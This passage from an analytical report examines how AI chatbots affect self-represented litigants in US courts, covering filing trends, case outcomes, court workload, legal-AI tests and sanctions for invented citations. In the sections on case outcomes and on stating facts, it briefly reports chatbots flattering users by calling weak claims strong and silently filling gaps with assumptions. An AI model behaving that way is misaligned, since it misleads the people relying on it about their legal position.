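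A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), used a different detector and looked only at self-represented plaintiffs. Across about 2.8 million federal cases from fiscal 2008 to 2025, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT to 16.9 percent after it. Cohen-Sasson then examined the text of 12,842 complaints in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, a catch-all for suits under various federal laws.

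His AI flag uses three features associated with AI prose in earlier research: sentences of similar length, words common in chatbot output, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked the complaints on each feature and flagged those whose three ranks averaged above the 75th percentile. Some people write like this without AI, so he compared the flagged share with the rate before ChatGPT. It rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, but by only 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

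The result does not depend much on where Cohen-Sasson set the threshold. The increase is 10.3 points with a stricter threshold and 15.4 with a looser one. The share of complaints with all three features grew from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, far more than expected from the growth of each feature alone. The flag still picks up some complaints written by humans, and it misses anyone who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

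Two such different methods are unlikely to find the same sharp rise by accident. Plaintiffs are clearly using AI to write complaints, but many of them might have sued anyway and written a worse complaint without it.

### Who the new plaintiffs are

In 79.4 percent of the flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. Some of these people may have sued before in another kind of case or another court, but that is true of both groups. The figures suggest that the rise does not come from a few habitual litigants using AI to file more and more cases, which would have little to do with access to justice.

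The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterwards, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest. Applying these shares to Cohen-Sasson's average quarterly counts shows roughly how much of the growth came from plaintiffs with and without waivers.

| Self-represented plaintiffs' cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Increase |
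| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a fee waiver | 1,756 | 2,306 | 550 (31%) |
| Without a fee waiver | 2,396 | 4,117 | 1,721 (72%) |
| All | 4,152 | 6,423 | 2,271 (55%) |

So more poor people also sued, but people without a waiver brought about three quarters of the additional cases. AI use does not explain the difference in any simple way. Among recent complaints that people wrote freely, 27.3 percent of the flagged ones and 24.4 percent of the others came with a waiver, a difference that could be due to chance.

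These figures suggest that in the federal courts the poorest have gained less than people somewhat better off. A chatbot can help with the complaint, but a plaintiff may also need a day off work or a stable address, which it cannot provide. The figures do not refute the claim about AI, which also covers the middle class. A fee waiver is only a rough sign of poverty, and someone who can pay the $405 filing fee may still be far from able to afford a lawyer.

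Some of the new plaintiffs are not short of money. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google who sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none would take the cases, partly because some did not want to fight institutions with far greater resources. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

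### Debt, politics and other possible causes

Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare with. Shah and Levy therefore say only that the rise is hard to explain without AI. Tashea thinks they neglect other explanations, and told Law360 that nobody has yet shown whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

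Zhang and colleagues came closest to a control group by comparing prisoners' petitions with all other civil cases in each of 89 federal districts. A local change, such as a new way of recording cases, would affect both groups. Relative to prisoners, the self-represented share among other litigants rose by 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Adjusting for a slight earlier trend reduces the 2025 figure to 5.7.

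This comparison has two weaknesses. About 90 percent of prisoners already had no lawyer, so their share had little room to grow. And anything that affects only people outside prison, such as credit card debt, remains in the result. (Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but the court records they used are public.)

Household debt is the main alternative explanation in the Georgetown Law response. Americans owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and lower-income borrowers were falling behind on more of their loans. Tashea argues that people who cannot pay their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But that would increase the number of defendants without lawyers, and in the federal courts that number fell. Most debt collection happens outside the federal courts, as the title of Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*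 (2026) suggests.

Financial hardship does not appear to be the main cause of the rise in plaintiffs without lawyers. Someone in debt might sue a lender or a credit bureau, or might no longer be able to pay a lawyer for a claim they would have brought anyway. But if hardship were the main cause, the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers should have risen, and it fell. Small-claims filings in California, which Zhang and colleagues also examined, did not rise either, although hardship should have affected those plaintiffs as much as anyone. AI saves them little drafting because they fill in a one-page form, and they generally appear without lawyers anyway.

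Tashea also points to the Great Recession and its aftermath. By his reading of Shah and Levy's data, the self-represented share rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012. In the official counts that Zhang and colleagues used, which leave out a few unusual districts, the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. Law360 reports that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. In Zhang and colleagues' 89 districts, they grew by 86 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

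The recent rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case-level records, which give somewhat higher shares than the official counts, the self-represented share fell from 14.1 percent in 2019 to 12.5 percent by 2021. It returned to 14.1 percent in 2022, which looks like a recovery from the pandemic. By 2025 it had reached 19.9 percent, well above what that recovery can explain.

Tashea's point about federal enforcement is harder to dismiss. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70 percent of its lawyers. People the government might once have protected may now be suing for themselves. These cuts cannot explain the rise to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, which ended almost four months before the new administration took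 office. But the biggest jump came in fiscal 2025, and civil rights cases make up most of the growth.

If weaker enforcement were the main cause of the rise in civil rights cases, lawyers should also have brought many more of them. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, cases from plaintiffs with lawyers were about 13 percent above their 2010–2022 average in fiscal 2025, while cases from plaintiffs without lawyers had doubled. This is only a partial test, because lawyers may refuse small claims that the government would have pursued. Immigration policy clearly added some cases too. Self-represented immigration cases, many of them petitions from detainees, rose by roughly 2,200 a year.

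AI is still the most likely main cause. It fits the timing, the spread across nearly every state and the change in the text of complaints, and no other explanation fits all three. How much of the rise AI explains is less certain, especially in 2025, when politics and AI were both changing quickly.

### More settlements at nearly the same odds

The outcomes of recent cases are hard to judge because many of the cases have not ended. Suppose half of all cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after 18 months. At the end of 2025, a researcher looking at finished cases filed in early 2025 would find only dismissals, and might conclude that judges had turned against plaintiffs.

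Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same 180 days to end. They keep only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end on December 31, 2025, and count only outcomes reached within 180 days of filing. A case from 2016 that settled in its tenth month drops out of the outcome figures, just as a similar case from 2025 would. The figures therefore describe only cases that ended quickly. For the second quarter of 2025, they cover a little over 4,000 cases, at a time when people without lawyers were involved in more than 10,000 new cases a quarter.

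| Outcome of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party clearly won | under 1% | under 1% |

Tashea reads the drop in clear losses from 19 to 13 percent as a sign that self-represented litigants are doing better. But most of them are plaintiffs, and a plaintiff whose case the judge dismisses has usually lost as well. Dismissals and clear losses together fell from 79 to 76 percent, which is a much smaller improvement.

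The number of settlements rose far more than the odds of getting one. Before AI, roughly 2,000 self-represented cases ended quickly each quarter, about 390 of them in a settlement. By the second quarter of 2025, over 4,000 ended quickly, more than 900 of them in a settlement. At the old rate of 19.5 percent, 4,000 cases would have produced 780 settlements, so about 390 of the roughly 510 additional settlements came from the larger number of cases and about 120 from better odds.

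More than 500 additional cases a quarter now end in a settlement, which improves access to justice if the settlements are worth having. But someone deciding whether to sue has nearly the same chances as before. The records don't include the settlement terms, so a defendant may have paid a fair sum, or only a few hundred dollars to avoid the cost of answering a long complaint, which AI makes easy to produce.

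Surprisingly, the odds did not fall. When suing becomes easier, people should bring weaker cases that they would once have dropped. Either the new cases are about as strong as the old ones, perhaps because drafting was hard enough to stop good claims as well as bad, or AI improves weaker cases enough to make up the difference. The averages fit both explanations, but AI helps people win only under the second.

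Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Among recent complaints that people wrote freely, those with the AI flag contained a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. (Some citations from chatbots are invented.) Yet judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent).

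He suggests several reasons. Federal courts require a plausible account of the facts, and a chatbot may be better at supplying law than at getting the relevant facts from the user. Because drafting is easier, people may file weak cases that the effort would once have deterred. Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, so a plaintiff may hear that a poor claim is a good one. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 about an opponent without a lawyer who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

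The difference in dismissals may be smaller than it looks, because Cohen-Sasson did not follow every case for the same length of time. AI use was growing, so flagged cases are newer on average, and more of the slow ones are still open. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of cases are dismissed after six months and half settle after 18, and that AI makes no difference. Of 200 flagged cases, 100 are two years old and 100 are one year old. Of 200 unflagged cases, 150 are two years old and 50 are one year old.

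| | Dismissed so far | Settled so far | Dismissals as a share of finished cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 flagged cases | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 200 unflagged cases | 100 | 75 | 57% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the age of the cases. Real cases do not divide so neatly, but a bias of this kind could account for a good part of Cohen-Sasson's 7.5 points. He acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort his results. People who use AI may also differ from those who do not. Some may have turned to it because every lawyer they asked thought their case was too weak.

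His finding also does not contradict Shah and Levy's. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases in his comparison, so even a true gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point.

Neither study found that AI helps people win in court. Cohen-Sasson's win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they count only cases that ended in a judgment for one side. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases and 8.4 percent of the others, but 6.4 percent is about three wins in 47 cases. The difference could easily be chance, and AI could be helping or hurting without the study detecting it.

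Neither study reports how results changed for plaintiffs with lawyers, so the stable odds for people without lawyers don't show whether the gap in outcomes between the two groups stayed the same, widened or narrowed.

### More work for judges

Shah and Levy measured courts' workload by counting docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing in a case. They used 54 of the 94 federal districts, which together handle about 80 percent of the relevant self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up 38 percent from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers rose 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5.

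Total early entries per court from self-represented cases grew by 158 percent. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87 percent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). Most of the additional work therefore comes from more people suing. So far, cases are not taking longer, as about the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic.

Tashea objects to calling this a burden, because the word blames people for using the only help they can afford. He has a point about the numbers, since a self-represented case now produces about as many entries as a case with lawyers, and lawyers are filing more as well. But an entry count probably understates the work. Judges have to read self-represented complaints generously and look for valid claims that are badly expressed, which takes longer when a chatbot has tripled their length. Patrick Schiltz,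 a federal judge in Minnesota, complained while dismissing a case that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

A heavier workload is also a problem for litigants. If judges have less time for each case, plaintiffs with good but badly written claims will probably be among the first to suffer. Colorado's federal court expects its civil caseload to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), though immigration detainees' petitions account for much of the increase.

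The proposals in this debate would change how courts handle self-represented litigants' cases rather than keep those litigants out. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, and letting judges use AI more freely. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that federal judges are urging courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting access. The Los Angeles Superior Court is already testing AI that helps staff check documents in debt cases. In early evaluations that Pew describes, it cut errors by 53 percent and time by 33 percent.

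### State courts, defendants and disputes that never reach court

State and local courts handle more than 90 percent of civil cases, including almost all eviction and debt collection cases. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there than in federal courts, because the fees are lower and the rules for complaints are looser. That is a reasonable guess, but evidence is only beginning to appear.

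Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, that people filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). That is about twice the federal figure of 18 percent, though the places differ and the methods may too. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that AI use rose most steeply among self-represented litigants. These findings show that AI has reached state courts, but not that more people are suing there or doing better.

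The federal studies also provide little evidence about defendants, who are most of the people without lawyers in eviction and debt cases. When AI helps a plaintiff sue, the number of cases rises, but helping a tenant doesn't change that number because her landlord has already filed. She would benefit by answering before the deadline, avoiding a default judgment or staying in her home a few weeks longer, and neither study measures any of these. The decline in self-represented defendants in federal court doesn't show whether AI helps tenants, since federal courts hear few cases like hers.

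Many disputes leave no court record. A chatbot might help a tenant write a letter that persuades the landlord to return her deposit, or explain to an angry customer that he has no case and save him the filing fee. Both would be successes, but in the court records they look the same as a person giving up a good claim because a chatbot wrongly told him the deadline had passed.

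## Testing AI legal help on people without lawyers

Court records cannot show how people who used AI would have fared without it. Randomized trials can estimate this, but few exist. Researchers have more often put legal questions to an AI system and graded the answers, which is quicker but doesn't test how well people without lawyers ask the questions or act on the answers.

The tenant in California must do six things: spot that the notice may be defective, learn her deadline, choose the right form, state the facts that matter, answer any motion from the landlord and speak at a hearing. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, and a mistake at any of them loses the case. If the chances are independent, she has a 53 percent chance of getting all six right. If a chatbot ensured that she got one of them right, her chance would rise to 59 percent. In real cases a mistake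 does not always lose the case, but a chatbot can still be very good at one task without changing many results.

People seem to use chatbots mainly for the early steps of a legal dispute. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey of 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16 percent) had asked a chatbot for help with it. According to Legal Futures, a British legal news site, they most often asked about their rights and options, and many also had the chatbot write or improve a letter.

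### Answers to legal questions

In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. Two legal experts graded the answers for accuracy and checked them for serious failures, such as a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, an invented source, an unsupported deadline, or a confident answer when the system should have asked for a missing fact.

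The researchers then added safeguards one at a time. The system first checked that its legal sources applied to the place and type of tenancy, then compared its statements with those sources. In the last version, it also chose whether to answer, ask for more information, decline or refer the person elsewhere.

| Share of 300 questions | Basic system | All safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 82.3% | 84.0% |
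| At least one serious failure | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Right choice between answering, asking, declining and referring | 68.3% | 88.7% |

The safeguards hardly changed accuracy but cut serious failures by almost three quarters. An answer can reach the right conclusion and still mislead a tenant, for instance by leaving out a condition her case does not meet, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether she can safely act on it. The test has no separate figure for deadlines, although a wrong deadline may be the most harmful mistake for a tenant who has just received court papers.

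Liang and colleagues' error rates come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and today's leading chatbots would probably make fewer mistakes. Earlier results were worse: *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave false information 58 percent of the time when asked about federal court cases, and Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time. In Stuff (2024), a technology magazine, researchers complained that chatbots' legal answers were too general to resolve anyone's problem. They also found the paid version of ChatGPT better than the free one, which would favour people with money even among those without lawyers.

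Markovich (2026) writes in *Scaling Justice* that by January 2026, general-purpose models routinely did better than the specialized legal chatbots of a year or two earlier on questions self-represented litigants are likely to ask, about procedure, next steps and preparing for a hearing. Markovich directs a trade association for companies that sell legal technology to the public. She says the remaining mistakes tend to be misunderstandings or overgeneralizations, not fabrications. She gives no figures and describes the testing as limited.

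Newer models do have scores on a narrower task that matters for answering a motion. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages in which a court cites an earlier case and asked them to choose which of five statements described what the earlier court had decided. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best among the ordinary chatbot models, with 88.2 percent correct. Demir then removed the right statement from the choices for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages and added the option "none of these". When no statement was right, Gemini still picked one 38 percent of the time. The other five chatbot models did so more often, up to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

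Someone answering a motion without a lawyer is often in the situation Demir created, wanting a case that supports their argument when there may not be one. A lawyer who found nothing would probably change the argument, but a chatbot may offer the nearest case it can find. Demir tested cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may well be less likely to do this. But the mistake is hard for a lay person to notice, because the case exists and the citation looks correct.

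### Spotting a defect and choosing a form

*AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford student team's attempt to build a tool for tenants facing eviction. The tool was meant to find defects in eviction notices, help a volunteer ask the tenant about other defences and then fill in California's standard answer form. The students first used fixed rules to search the notice for certain patterns, but accuracy stayed at around 20 percent. They had more success with a language model that worked through a written test for each defect and had to quote the words in the notice that proved the defect.

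Another team worked on a tool for tenants who had already lost by default. It would interview the tenant, draft a statement explaining why the court should reopen the case, and assemble the papers to file. None of the class's five tools was ready for the public by the summer of 2026. Most of the students had never built an AI tool before and had only six months, so a company could presumably do better. Still, their experience suggests that a convincing demonstration is much easier to produce than a tool a legal aid group would trust with clients.

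Courts have also found it hard to tell people which uses of AI are safe. *When courts meet GenAI* (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026) describes a team that tried to sort uses into red, amber and green in guidance for self-represented litigants. The team struggled through several drafts because the same use could be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. For example, asking a chatbot to explain a form is low-risk only if the person has the right form.

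### Stating the facts

A chatbot's legal advice depends on the facts the user provides, and lay people often leave out important ones. *LexPilot* (2026) includes a small experiment with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. They read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then, from memory, wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6 percent of the key facts and the others 68.1 percent, although their messages were nearly as long. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much. A real plaintiff would also know the case far better than these students did, but would be more upset and perhaps less willing to mention unfavourable facts.

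Lou and Shin build a wider argument on this difficulty. Tests of legal AI, they say, use questions that lawyers have already edited to remove irrelevant details and make the legal issue clear, so they measure how well AI works for a lawyer. Somebody without a lawyer may bury the important fact in a long story, or start from a mistaken idea of the law that the chatbot then accepts. If developers improve only what the tests measure, lawyers could gain more from each new model than their unrepresented opponents do.

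Lou and Shin's own experiment is a modest start. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark and added either typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But the typing errors appeared in every second, third or fourth word, which is more than most people make, and the models were already old. Their case is stronger on missing facts. They cite a test, not limited to law, in which models filled a gap in the request with an assumption 41 percent of the time and continued without telling the user.

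Unlike a form, a chatbot can also ask follow-up questions. The last safeguard in the Australian test relied on this, and it produced most of the improvement in the system's choice between answering and asking. A well-designed chatbot might therefore draw out facts that a tenant forgets to mention, much as a lawyer does in a first interview. Long conversations can still lead to omissions, however. One of the Stanford prototypes, which interviewed disabled tenants and wrote letters to their landlords, could leave out a request from early in the interview.

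*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports finding no research on whether lay people can tell good legal writing from bad when a chatbot produces it. There also seems to be no controlled trial in which people without lawyers used AI to answer a motion or prepare for a hearing, though there are individual stories about motions, such as that of a Google manager who used AI and partly defeated a university's motion to dismiss.

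### A self-help website for tenants in Arizona

The closest trial with evidence on what happens in court tested an older technology, a website that Daniel Bernal and his colleagues built before ChatGPT existed for tenants facing eviction in Arizona. Tenants could look up their case, check possible defences, sign up for text reminders, download arguments to use in court and generate an answer or a counterclaim. The team wrote the materials in English and Spanish, and student interns mailed them to tenants with a link to the site, according to Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*.

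*Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) reports the randomized trial that followed. Tenants who received the materials were no more likely to come to court and did no better there. They were significantly more likely to end up owing their landlords more money.

Some groups of tenants did worse than others. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) summarizes the later published version of the study. The materials made Hispanic tenants more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets officers remove a tenant. They also made corporate landlords less likely to drop their cases.

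The researchers suggest that the materials disrupted an arrangement that had worked tolerably well. Without the materials, Hispanic tenants did better than other tenants, perhaps because they tended to pay or settle. Tenants of corporate landlords were also more likely than others to have their cases dismissed, often after a settlement, since these landlords seem to use eviction suits partly to collect rent. A tenant who learned about her defences may have annoyed her landlord by resisting, without resisting enough to win.

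That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Researchers who divide a sample into enough groups will usually find one that did badly by chance, so the results for particular groups are weaker evidence than the lack of any overall benefit. A chatbot is also a better tool than the Arizona website. It could ask the tenant whether she can pay, warn her that the landlord may no longer be willing to settle if she fights, and explain this in whatever language she speaks. But it could also tell her that her case is strong just because she seems to want to hear that.

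### People who never come to court

A more basic difficulty is that most tenants in some courts never appear. Fronteras Desk's *Study* reports that tenants were absent in 77 percent of 1,097 eviction cases from Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2018 and 2019, and that the judge usually ruled against the absent tenants.

Suppose tenants who miss their hearing always lose, 10 percent of those who attend win, and a website doubles that to 20 percent. If 23 percent of tenants attend, the website raises the share of all tenants who win from 2.3 to 4.6 percent. Even though the website greatly helps tenants who attend, researchers would need about 1,000 tenants with access to it and 1,000 without to detect the difference reliably.

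Some tenants miss eviction hearings because they don't know that they have a court date, and others because they think they will lose whatever they do. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, was designed to separate these two reasons among tenants in Philadelphia. A text message may be enough for the first group, but the second needs a reason to believe that going is worthwhile, which a chatbot could give them if they think of asking it.

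LAist's *Got an eviction notice?* describes a 2022 California website that helps tenants file a response to an eviction suit. A local housing organizer said that tenants often move out before the case begins, because losing can damage their credit and their chance of renting again. Tenants who use the site gain at least ten days to amend the response and find a lawyer. One of the people behind the site expected it to do more good in places with more legal aid. On that view, a document tool helps people least when they cannot get a human lawyer. The Memphis researchers likewise found that help with a form was not enough by itself.

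### The Los Angeles trials

Stanford researchers are testing several of these ideas with the Los Angeles Superior Court. In 2023, more than half of the tenants in the county's eviction cases filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, according to Stanford University. The team studied about 150,000 filings and interviewed more than 100 court users before choosing what to test.

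The largest trial tests the notice that tells tenants about the lawsuit. Bernal runs it with Aviv Caspi, one of the researchers behind the Memphis trial. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi 2026), the trial's registration, describes a study of 20,000 cases. Each tenant receives one of five versions of the notice, with or without text reminders, and the last digit of the case number determines which of the ten combinations they get. Some of the new notices link to the court documents or to an online tool for filing an answer.

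The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, loses by default, gets a lawyer or has the case dismissed, and whether the court issues an order for removal. About 40 percent of tenants file an answer with the current notice. With this many cases, the researchers should be able to detect a rise of about 3 percentage points from a redesigned notice and 2 points from text messages. They also hope to track tenants' credit scores and how long tenants stay in their homes.

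The new notices were to go out between April and September 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027, so results are still some way off. They will provide little direct evidence about AI, because neither the notices nor the reminders use it, but they will show whether better information at the start of a case gets people to respond. If it does not, a chatbot that offers better information later is less likely to help.

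Stanford University describes two AI tools that the team will test separately. One asks litigants about their problem and directs them to a suitable source of legal help. The other looks for legal errors in a landlord's or creditor's request for a default judgment, so that court staff can catch them before the court enters judgment. Unusually, the second tool can help defendants who don't open a website, describe the facts or even know about the lawsuit. A similar tool reduced staff errors in the court's debt cases, but it is not yet known whether defendants then lose less often. The team is also designing an online platform for settling disputes with AI's help.

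Claims that AI already helps people win in court rest mostly on individual cases. Chatbots can probably give many people a better answer than they would otherwise get, but nobody has yet shown in an experiment that those people keep their homes more often or pay less of a disputed debt.

### One success and one failure

In 2024 Lynn White, who lived in a trailer park in Long Beach, California, lost a jury trial over an eviction notice. She faced more than $55,000 in back rent and penalties and could no longer use the lawyer she had found through a tenants' group. According to Pathak (2026), she gave ChatGPT her documents and a detailed account of the facts, then asked follow-up questions. NBC News reported in 2025 that she had won her appeal. She said AI identified possible errors in the judge's procedural decisions and drafted her papers.

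AI helped White spot a legal issue and put it in writing. She also had advantages that many tenants lack, including the record of a full trial and the patience to question the chatbot's answers at length. Her case shows that a chatbot can help with a hard legal task, but it doesn't show how often people who try this succeed.

Kelly Bartholomew, who had no lawyer, asked Oregon's Court of Appeals to review a dispute with the state's Public Utility Commission. The papers cited three cases that do not exist. According to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, the court dismissed the request for that reason in April 2026, so Bartholomew lost the review regardless of the merits of the dispute.

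### Invented citations and sanctions

Charlotin's database, the main source on this kind of error, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that AI made up. It had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases up to the start of June, about 60 percent from self-represented litigants and 40 percent from lawyers. A separate British tracker, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

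These numbers are small compared with the number of lawsuits. About 720 of the American cases were in federal courts. If 60 percent of those involved self-represented litigants, that is roughly 430 cases, or about one in 300 of the approximately 130,000 federal cases in which people without lawyers took part between fiscal 2023 and May 2026. The true rate must be higher, because the database includes only people whose invented citations a court noticed and wrote about.

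The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible. Some of the fall may come from delays in finding recent decisions. Demir also cites research finding that invented citations did not decline steadily from one ChatGPT model to the next, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best model of mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is now a year old. More people are also using AI in court, so even a steady count would probably mean a lower rate.

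Subtler mistakes are harder to count. In 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database when Demir wrote, somebody had cited a real case for a point it does not support. A litigant can often check on a free website whether a case exists, but has to read and understand the case to find out what it decided. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that self-represented litigants generally have no access to the commercial databases lawyers use, and that many do not know AI can invent cases.

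The rules make little allowance for this. *From Process to Evidence* explains that in New York, everyone who signs a court paper vouches for it, whether or not they are a lawyer. In March 2026, a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* that its earlier decisions against invented citations apply equally to people without lawyers, according to California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*. In practice, judges are often more lenient. The table sorts 50 decisions in Charlotin's database, nearly all American and all from 31 March to 8 April 2026, by the most serious result for the person responsible.

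| Result | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty listed | 9 | 1 |
| Warning or reprimand only | 16 | 4 |
| Order to explain the citations | 2 | 5 |
| Court struck or ignored the filing | 3 | 0 |
| Costs, disqualification or other sanction | 1 | 5 |
| Court dismissed the case or claim | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 15 |

Most self-represented litigants in this group received a warning or no penalty. Lawyers faced the largest bills, including $55,597 and $35,603, and judges reported some of them to licensing authorities. Yet four of the 35 self-represented litigants lost their case or claim at least partly because of the citations. Dismissing a case is a small burden for a court, but the litigant may lose everything the case was worth.

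Fines for people without lawyers are less common. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 in the United States between mid-2023 and early 2026. These fines tend to follow a warning. In a case described on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a court told a litigant to check his citations, found dozens of false or misrepresented cases in his later filings, and fined him $2,900. He blamed editing errors and did not admit to using AI. Another Bloomberg Government article, on workers who sue their employers, notes that judges have been advised to weigh sanctions against access to the courts.

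Fake citations are also only the most visible kind of error. A judge can check whether a cited case exists but won't see a defence that a chatbot failed to mention, and nobody keeps a database of missed defences. These omissions may explain part of the higher dismissal rate among AI-flagged complaints.

### Who pays for a mistake

A lawyer's mistake can hurt a client as badly as a chatbot's mistake can hurt its user. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case, *Couvrette*, in which lawyers filed papers that bore signs of AI-invented citations. The court imposed $15,500 in sanctions on the plaintiffs and their out-of-state lawyer and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

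A client who gets bad help from a lawyer can complain to the lawyer's licensing body, dispute the fee, or sue for malpractice. To win the suit, the client usually has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that the original case would have gone better without the mistake. Many lawyers carry insurance that pays such claims, although most states do not require it.

A chatbot user has far fewer remedies than a lawyer's client. No licensing body hears complaints about chatbots, and a user of a free service has no fee to recover. Providers' terms generally warn users not to rely on the answers as professional advice and limit the company's liability. A user could still sue under consumer protection or product liability law, but would have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty despite those terms, and then prove that the advice changed the result.

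Someone other than the user may be the first to sue over a chatbot's legal advice. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, claiming that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. The insurer wants compensation for itself, not for the woman. New York legislators have considered a bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal advice and allow civil suits against their owners.

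For small disputes, the difference in remedies is smaller in practice. The right to sue a bad adviser, like the adviser's help, is worth most to people with a lot of money at stake. A tenant who wrongly loses $2,300 because of a careless lawyer would struggle to find a second lawyer to sue the first, since proving the claim would cost more than it could bring in. She could still file a free complaint, which might lead to discipline but would seldom get her money back. A company that loses a large case through its lawyer's carelessness has a claim worth bringing and probably an insurer to pay it.

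## Comparing the gains of people who have lawyers

The other side of a case can use AI too. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are in a dispute, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the combined quality of both sides' work. If the landlord's work is three times as good as the tenant's, the tenant has a 25 percent chance. If AI doubles the quality of her work alone, her chance rises to 40 percent. If it doubles the quality of both sides' work, her chance stays at 25 percent. If it doubles the quality of hers and improves the landlord's by half, her chance rises to 31 percent.

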